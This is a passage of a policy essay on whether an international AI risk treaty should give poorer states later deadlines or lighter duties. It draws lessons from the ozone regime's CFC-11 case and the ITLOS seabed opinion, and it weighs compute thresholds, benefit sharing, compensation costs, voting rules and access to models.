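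Later studies traced about 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. Emissions have fallen considerably since 2018, Axios reported in *UN report* (2023). But the treaty still has trouble with substances that factories make as by-products or raw materials, which it partly exempts. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* found that the region was still releasing about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-depleting chemical, more than a decade after the ban on most uses.

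The CFC-11 case is therefore weak evidence against giving poorer states more time, since the extra time had already ended. It is better evidence that a common limit needs monitoring even after every state has accepted it and many have received money to comply. China had been one of the Fund's largest recipients.

### Why the ozone layer could wait

Each tonne of CFCs does little damage, and the total harm depends on how much chlorine builds up over decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate that CFC-11 emissions fell from about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 54,000 in 2002, eight years before Article 5 states had to phase out CFCs. Cuts in richer countries had far outweighed growth in poorer ones. CFC emissions, like carbon dioxide emissions, add up across countries, so cuts in one country helped offset delay in another.

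Scientists could also check the total without inspecting factories, because CFC-11 spreads around the world once it is in the air, and a few instruments on remote islands and mountains can measure it. Five or six years passed between the start of the illegal emissions and the paper that revealed them. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* calls this quick, which is reasonable for a gas that stays in the air for about 50 years.

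The damage to the ozone layer is also slowly reversible. Natural processes remove about 2 per cent of the CFC-11 in the air each year, the Associated Press (2018) reported. If present policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The delay almost certainly harmed some people, and the recovery doesn't help those who developed skin cancer in the meantime, but governments could estimate the damage in advance and tighten the rules if it proved worse than expected.

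Waiting also made the phase-out cheaper for poorer states. Richer states had to switch first, so their companies developed substitutes that poorer states could buy later. Until those substitutes were affordable, a family in India that wanted a refrigerator had to buy one that used CFCs.

### Ten years in AI

A ten-year delay would cover a large part of AI's development. Ten years ago, nobody had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Suppose a treaty banned models that take 10²⁷ operations to train, but let some states wait ten years before applying the ban. If the computation needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, the rate Epoch AI estimated, it would halve 15 times during the delay, falling by a factor of about 33,000. Training a model equivalent to a banned one would then take about 3 × 10²² operations. By MIRI's figures, 16 chips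 that cost $500,000 in total in 2025 could do this in three weeks.

The trend may not last that long, but even at half the pace, the computation needed would fall about 180-fold. By the time the last states had to comply, far more people could be able to break the rule. CFC production became easier to police as the market shrank and substitutes improved, whereas AI training could become harder to police each year.

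A breach of limits on AI could also do much more harm than the CFC-11 breach did. The extra CFC-11 amounted to less than 4 per cent of peak emissions. Scientists had time to find the source, the Chinese government had time to close factories, and the ozone layer kept recovering. If a company in an exempt state published a model that could help someone make a contagious virus, inspectors might find the company within a week and still be unable to recall the copies. A state might promise to use such a model only for its own "basic domestic needs", in the words of Article 5, but copies would be much easier to smuggle than CFCs, which come in heavy steel cylinders.

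The ozone regime gave poorer countries more time to phase out CFCs because they still needed them for refrigerators. That reason mostly doesn't apply to AI, since a ban on catastrophic capabilities would still let poorer countries use most of the useful AI tools from the first day. For the rare medical model with no safer substitute, controlled access would meet the need better than a ten-year delay.

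The per-person threshold would also work badly for AI chips. A cluster of 500,000 chips could train a frontier model, but in India it would amount to one chip for every 2,900 people. Luxembourg would reach the same ratio with about 230 chips. Dividing by population made sense for CFCs because every person might want a refrigerator, but a cluster is no less dangerous in a populous country.

Some duties in an AI treaty are less urgent than a ban. If Malawi took three extra years to put its incident reports into a common format, other countries would lose some information but would probably be no less safe.

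### Nauru's question about the seabed

The seabed case began with a poor state that worried about having too much responsibility. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants minerals from the seabed beyond national waters needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a state to sponsor it. In 2008, Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources, which applied to explore an area reserved for the Authority and developing states.

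Nauru's government couldn't carry out seabed mining itself, so it relied on foreign businesses and feared the bill if something went wrong. It warned that a state that mines on land generally risks only what it already has, but a state that sponsors mining in international waters could end up "losing more than it actually has". In 2010, Nauru proposed asking for a legal opinion, and the International Seabed Authority's council sent three questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

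The Seabed Disputes Chamber unanimously held in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011) that a sponsoring state must make its best efforts to ensure that the company follows the rules. The standard of care "has to be more severe for the riskier activities". A contract with the company isn't enough to meet this duty, and the state also needs laws and officials to enforce them. Its environmental rules may be stricter than the International Seabed Authority's but not weaker.

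These general duties "apply equally to all sponsoring States, whether developing or developed". The Chamber's main reason was that the convention favours developing states only where it specifically provides for this, and its provisions on sponsors' responsibilities do not. The judges also warned that if poorer states had lighter duties, companies from richer states could set up subsidiaries there "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls". The spread of such sponsoring states "of convenience" would "jeopardize uniform application of the highest standards of protection of the marine environment".

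The Chamber did allow for differences in capability. The Authority's regulations require sponsors to take the precautionary approach as the Rio Declaration describes it, "according to their capabilities". The requirements therefore "may be stricter for the developed than for the developing sponsoring States". They depend on how much expertise and equipment a country has for the activity in question, rather than on whether it is classed as developed or developing. The Chamber did not extend this flexibility to the separate duty to follow best environmental practices. Under the general duty of care, no sponsor may ignore plausible signs of danger.

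The Chamber partly reassured Nauru's government about what it might have to pay. A sponsoring state owes compensation only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused damage. If the state took all necessary and appropriate measures and the company still caused damage, the company is liable, and the state does not have to cover what the company can't pay. The Chamber suggested that governments consider a trust fund for damage that nobody else would cover.

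### What carries over from the seabed

The Chamber's concern about subsidiaries applies even more to AI, since a developer can move to a lenient state more easily than a mining company can move its ships and equipment. The opinion also shows that a poor state can have the same duty as a rich one and still get special treatment. Poisel (2012), in *Deep Seabed Mining*, reads the opinion as setting the highest standard of care for every sponsor, rich or poor. The convention also reserves half of the proposed contract areas for the Authority and developing states, and provides for them to receive training and technology.

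But the Chamber was interpreting an existing treaty, and it said that some rules could give poorer states lighter duties. The drafters of an AI treaty could therefore include such rules, although they would still have to deal with the problem of states of convenience.

The flexible standard of precaution is also safer in seabed mining than it would be in AI. A mining company needs the Authority's approval as well as its sponsoring state's, so experts at the Authority may notice a danger that Nauru's officials have missed. No international body licenses frontier models, so if Malawi's regulator could meet its duty with a simpler risk assessment than France's, a developer could choose the simpler assessment and nobody else would have to check its work. Limits on liability would also be a problem. A trust fund might pay to clean up a damaged stretch of seabed, but no fund could compensate the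 victims of an engineered pandemic in every country.

There is also little evidence of how well the seabed rules work, because nobody mined the international seabed commercially in the 14 years after the opinion. In April 2025, The Metals Company, the Canadian firm that now owns Nauru Ocean Resources, applied to the United States, which has never joined the convention, for permission to mine under American law without the Authority's approval. The Chamber had worried that companies would seek lenient treatment in poor member states, but The Metals Company sought it from a rich state outside the treaty.

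## One risk limit with different duties, dates and benefits

Like the seabed convention, an AI treaty could hold every state to the same general duty while giving poorer states special help. Suppose it bans any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and the ban applies in Malawi and France from the same day. The two countries could still differ in what they report, when their regulators must be ready, who pays for tests, which permitted models they can use and how much their votes count.

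Any such arrangement must neither let anyone raise the total risk of catastrophe nor leave latecomers permanently behind. A treaty that kept everyone safe by giving today's leading companies a monopoly would meet only the first requirement.

### What published proposals provide

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves most of the detail to later agreements, called protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for AI, and *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas) discusses how to design one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* ends by recommending a "conditional AI safety treaty". *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) offers a less demanding plan for the UN's annual talks.

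| Proposal | Common limit | Help for states without AI developers | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Four tiers of risk, with the highest forbidden everywhere | An agency that audits where a state can't; separate protocols on access and benefits | A political council |
| Villalobos and Maas | Firm red lines in the convention itself | AI benefits and market access for states that comply | The states that negotiate the convention |
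| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Audits above a compute threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Benefit sharing and trade as incentives to join | National AI safety institutes |
| Camelli and de Mooij | None, only a common framework for testing frontier models | Regional computing centres and a voluntary trust fund | Not applicable |

None of the four gives poorer states a laxer limit, but the draft by Cass-Beggs and colleagues could permit one. It forbids states to allow AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to the world, "unless authorized to do so by the international community". A council could use this clause to license a dangerous project in one country, so the draft would need to specify who could authorise such a project and on what grounds.

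The order of negotiations is a bigger problem for latecomers. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want an early protocol on safety, with access and benefit sharing in separate ones. They say governments can work on several at once. In biodiversity law, however, the biosafety protocol entered into force ten years after the main convention and the benefit-sharing protocol 21 years after it, according to Villalobos and Maas. On that schedule, poorer states would wait until 2049 for their share of the benefits from an AI treaty that began in 2028.

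Villalobos and Maas would list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. But latecomers would be safer if the main benefits were in the same document as the limit, because they have the most bargaining power before they sign.

### Duties that depend on AI capability

A treaty could base each state's duties on the AI activity in its territory, whatever its income. The table gives one possible version.

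| What the state has | What it must do |
|---|---|
| No large data centre or frontier developer | Outlaw models above the limit and report serious incidents |
| A large data centre | Also register the chips, identify customers and admit inspectors |
| A frontier developer | Also require outside tests, protect model weights, share safety research and pay into a common fund |

Malawi would be in the first row, and the United States and China in the third. Abu Dhabi's planned cluster would put the United Arab Emirates in at least the second row, even if an American company did all the training there. China could not avoid the heaviest duties by calling itself a developing country.

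This arrangement doesn't raise the permitted risk, because the same models are illegal in every row. But a developer might try to hide in a state with few inspectors, or split a training run between several small data centres. The threshold for "large" would therefore have to be well below the frontier, and developers would have to report their total computing use across all countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends that cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computing power each one uses, which would help inspectors find split runs.

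The common fund could pay for a new developer's safety tests until the developer had substantial revenue, so that the cost of these duties would not hold back latecomers. A company in Bangalore would still have to pass the same tests as OpenAI.

### Later dates for institutions

A poorer state could have five extra years to set up a regulator and adopt the common reporting format. It would still have to ban models above the risk limit from the first day. It should also send warnings about serious incidents from then on, since an official can email one before the country has a national database.

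Giving a state more time to set up a regulator could increase the risk unless there is another safeguard. A company might release a model from that country without anyone having checked whether it was legal. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose an agency that would handle licences and audits directly in countries without an accredited body. If developers there needed the agency's approval, the state could have the extra time without letting an untested model through.

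Long delays could also hurt the country that receives them. After ten years without evaluators of its own, Malawi would still depend on foreigners to tell it which models were dangerous. The extra time should therefore come with money, training and a date by which the new regulator takes over from the agency.

### Paid-for evaluation

The evaluators do not need to be based in every country. *International Agreements on AI Safety* mentions a proposal for regional safety institutes to support states that lack the expertise or money for audits. If each institute cost $40 million a year, six would cost $240 million, about the yearly amount governments have just agreed for the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund.

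Paying for tests lowers the risk if the testers can refuse approval. Paying is less useful if they can't examine the models properly. Some tests require access to a model's weights, and according to the same review, an institute may get it only for models developed in its own jurisdiction. An institute in Nairobi might then have to accept American results for American models. It could still use ordinary access to test whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili or Chichewa, which an American team might neglect to do.

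Helping poor countries pay for compliance matters even more if a treaty restricts trade. One proposal in the review would certify states that meet international standards and require them to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A poor country could then lose access to useful AI because it couldn't afford inspectors. Funding the inspectors would prevent this without lowering the standard.

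### Access to models

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to invent it. They support this with two cases. In the seventeenth century, the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, invented forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959, Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use it for free.

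The argument supports sharing AI but not a right to create more danger. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat risk control as a separate matter and accept that human rights limit how people may use a technology. They also acknowledge that an argument from basic needs loses force once those needs are met.

Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. Access is the quickest to provide because the model already exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways to provide access. In one, users send requests to a model on the owner's computers. In the other, the owner transfers the model to a licensed organisation in another country, which runs it for local users.

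Under the first method, the owner keeps the weights, so nobody abroad can copy them and remove the safeguards. But the owner can raise the price or cut users off. Under the second, a local operator is more independent and can adapt the model more freely, but thieves have another copy to target. Neither method should allow anyone to use a model above the limit.

Requiring leaders to offer their exempted models to latecomers at cost would narrow the gap left by grandfathering, the exemption for existing models. But access to a model, however good, does little to help a country build its own AI. Latecomers would still need engineers and chips for that.

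### Public computing power

Shared computing centres would give latecomers more experience of building AI. Camelli and de Mooij cite a UN agency's finding that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing facilities, partly paid for by development banks, with mandates to serve developing countries. The facilities would use published criteria and independent review to give priority to projects in the public interest. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) suggests a shared facility modelled on CERN. It also proposes a centre for training and technical help, similar to the one the UN runs for climate technology.

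A publicly owned cluster can still be dangerous. MIRI estimates that 16 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²² operations in a week. At that rate, a public centre with 10,000 such chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ in about 16 weeks. If 500 research groups shared the centre equally, each would have 20 chips, enough for a run of roughly 10²² a week. The centre could serve all of them without helping anyone reach the frontier, as long as its managers stopped users from pooling their shares for a forbidden run.

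A permanent cap of 20 chips per group would hold latecomers back, though. A good team in Accra should be able to apply for more, up to the common limit, after the same safety checks a company in California would face. Otherwise the public centre would be useful for university courses but wouldn't help anyone compete.

### What compensation would cost

Access may not make up for everything a country loses by keeping to the limit. Take a state with an annual output of $500 billion, roughly the size of Vietnam's economy. If the limit reduces its growth by 0.2 percentage points a year for five years, output is $1 billion lower in the first year and $5 billion lower in the fifth, a total loss of about $15 billion over the period. Unless faster growth later closes the gap, the state continues to lose about $5 billion a year.

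Only growth lost because of the limit should count. If permitted tools provided so much of AI's benefit that the limit reduced the state's growth by only 0.1 percentage points a year, the loss over five years would be about $7.5 billion. Nobody can observe growth that didn't happen, so every government would have reason to choose a high estimate. A fixed payment formula would avoid arguments over how much each country would have grown without the limit.

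Known pledges for AI capacity-building are small by comparison. Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, began at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. Guterres has set a target of $3 billion for the proposed Global Fund on AI. Even if he raised all of it, the fund would cover only a fifth of the loss in the example, for one country. There are other pledges, and all such funding is meant to build skills and infrastructure rather than replace lost income, but the difference in scale is still large.

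The sum becomes much larger if every developing country qualifies. Those other than China have a combined output of very roughly $25 trillion, so the same loss of growth would cost them $750 billion over five years, or $150 billion a year. That is half of the new climate finance goal and about a fifth of what the largest American technology companies expect to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Full compensation is very unlikely, so a treaty would have to give priority to the poorest states and provide much of the benefit in kind. Serving a medical model to another million patients may cost its owner little, even if the service is worth a great deal to the patients.

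### Who would pay

Leading states could pay according to how much frontier training takes place in their territory, which would tie their payments to the risk they create. They could recover the money from developers. A levy of 0.4 per cent on the $750 billion of infrastructure spending would raise $3 billion a year, enough for the one country in the example.

A tax on AI use would do less for the poorest countries. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), warns that countries with chips and model companies will benefit from taxing them while others fall behind. It proposes usage-based taxes that benefit both groups. But people in the poorest countries still use little AI, so Malawi would get almost nothing if each government kept the revenue it collected.

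An international fund could share out the money by need instead. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that the country hosting an AI company doesn't have the only legitimate claim to its profits, because workers, users and researchers elsewhere may have contributed to them. The possible responses it lists include internationally governed funds, royalties and formulas for dividing profits between countries.

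Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention the Windfall Clause, under which companies would promise to give away profits above a threshold such as 1 per cent of world output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, far above any company's present profits. The promise costs companies little now, which makes it easier to obtain, but it would do nothing for a state that loses growth in the next five years.

### A larger say in setting the limit

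Countries also have to agree on who decides how much risk is acceptable, and money doesn't resolve that. Under the conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, national AI safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold. They have the expertise, but most of them belong to rich countries. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a "globally representative process" for decisions about risks to everyone, but they don't specify how votes would be counted.

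Countries excluded from negotiating a treaty can also decline to join it. Villalobos and Maas point out that Brazil didn't join the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention until 2022, and that India still hadn't joined when they wrote, partly because neither had helped negotiate it. India's membership matters more for an AI treaty than it did for the cybercrime convention, since a large country outside the limit could eventually host a frontier developer.

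The double majority used by the Multilateral Fund could work for AI. Any decision to loosen the limit would need a majority among states with frontier developers and another among the rest. Neither group could loosen the limit alone, so latecomers could stop the leaders from accepting more risk on everyone's behalf. Most states would be in the second group, so small countries would have real influence.

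If tightening the limit also needed both majorities, American and Chinese officials could block a response to a newly discovered danger. The treaty could let a scientific body impose a stricter limit for six months, after which both groups would have to confirm it. Leaders might still reject this provision because a stricter limit could halt an expensive project. A state wanting more caution in the meantime could adopt a stricter limit at home.

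A vote alone doesn't help latecomers catch up, but it lets them oppose exemptions that would keep them behind. It is less useful to a state whose only evidence comes from the developers.

### Graduation and who decides it

Special treatment needs an end date or a condition that ends it. At the World Trade Organization, members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries. China's government said in 2025 that it would seek no new special treatment in negotiations there, but it made that choice itself. An AI treaty that relied on such choices would let the most capable states decide when their own privileges end.

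The UN's list of least developed countries has a more objective procedure. Experts review income, health, education and economic vulnerability every three years. To leave the list, a country normally has to meet the criteria at two reviews and then has at least three years to prepare, so the process takes six years or more. That pace is reasonable for trade preferences but too slow for AI.

An AI treaty could base a state's safety duties on its computing power and frontier training, and use income per head to decide whether it pays for evaluation and access or receives help with them. If an Indian company began training frontier models, the Indian government would take on the heavier duties at once. Rural clinics in Bihar would keep their cheap access to a diagnostic model, because most Indians would be no richer. Qatar would have fewer duties than India in that case, but it would pay for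 its own evaluators.

Heavier duties would begin automatically at a set threshold, which the council could change for future years but not waive for a particular state. A government that disputed the inspectors' measurement could appeal to a tribunal, but would have to keep to the heavier duties until the tribunal decided. Financial help should fall gradually as income rises, because a sudden cutoff would give governments a reason to stay just below it.

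Under this rule, a state can't keep light duties while its AI industry grows. Latecomers that reach the frontier lose only their exemption from duties that other frontier states already have, so the rule doesn't penalize them for success.

### Late payments

Critics can point to climate finance, where richer countries promised in 2009 to provide poorer ones with $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count, they reached about $83 billion in 2020 and didn't pass $100 billion until 2022. Most of the public money came as loans. A government that accepted an AI limit in return for similar promises could lose growth immediately and wait years for the compensation.

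Defenders can answer that the treaty could collect the money differently. States could pay the first few years' costs into the fund before the limit took effect, and developers could pay their levy as a condition of each licence. A developer that paid late would lose permission to train its next model. The penalty would then fall on the party that owed the money, and poorer states' safeguards would stay in force.

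The weakness of this reply is that the American and Chinese governments would have to enforce it against their own companies. Advance payment is more dependable, but it covers only the years the leaders are willing to fund at the start.

### Access that spreads danger

Sharing AI can also make it more dangerous, because more people have the chance to misuse a model and there are more copies to steal. A model that passed its tests may have an ability that the testers missed, and recalling it will be harder if it is already running in 60 countries when someone discovers this.

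A treaty can reduce this danger by offering different kinds of access to different models. Anyone could download a crop-disease program that poses no serious risk. A hospital might use a powerful medical model through the model owner's computers, with checks on who sends requests and what they ask.

Defenders can add that a state is more likely to respect the limit if it gets something in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares such a deal with biosafety agreements, because failures in poorer countries can threaten richer ones. Leading states might therefore share AI out of self-interest. Sharing would still add a risk of misuse, which testers would have to count when deciding whether a model was safe enough to share.

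### Access that leaders can withdraw

In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refinery partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refinery. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A country that ran its hospitals on a foreign AI model would have much more to lose from a similar cutoff. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects how AI's benefits spread, so a poor state might lose access because of which country it sides with.

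Withdrawing access can be a legitimate way to enforce the limit. Villalobos and Maas suggest making some AI benefits conditional on compliance, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime does with nuclear technology. A state that hosted a forbidden training run should not keep receiving subsidised chips. But if an American president alone could decide who had complied, he could also threaten to withdraw access to win a trade dispute. An independent tribunal should decide who has complied, and essential services such as hospitals should have time to find a replacement before losing access.

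Practical arrangements can reduce the damage from a broken promise. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends open standards, contractual safeguards and "portable workloads", programs that users can move from one provider to another. A health ministry could keep contracts with both an American and a Chinese supplier and test every few months whether it could switch between them.

A local copy of a model best protects a state against losing access, but it is the hardest to recall if the model proves dangerous. Poorer states could keep local copies of models well below the limit and use the strongest permitted models remotely. The local models would be enough for most clinics and schools. If a leader cut off remote access, these states would lose some quality, but their essential services would keep running.
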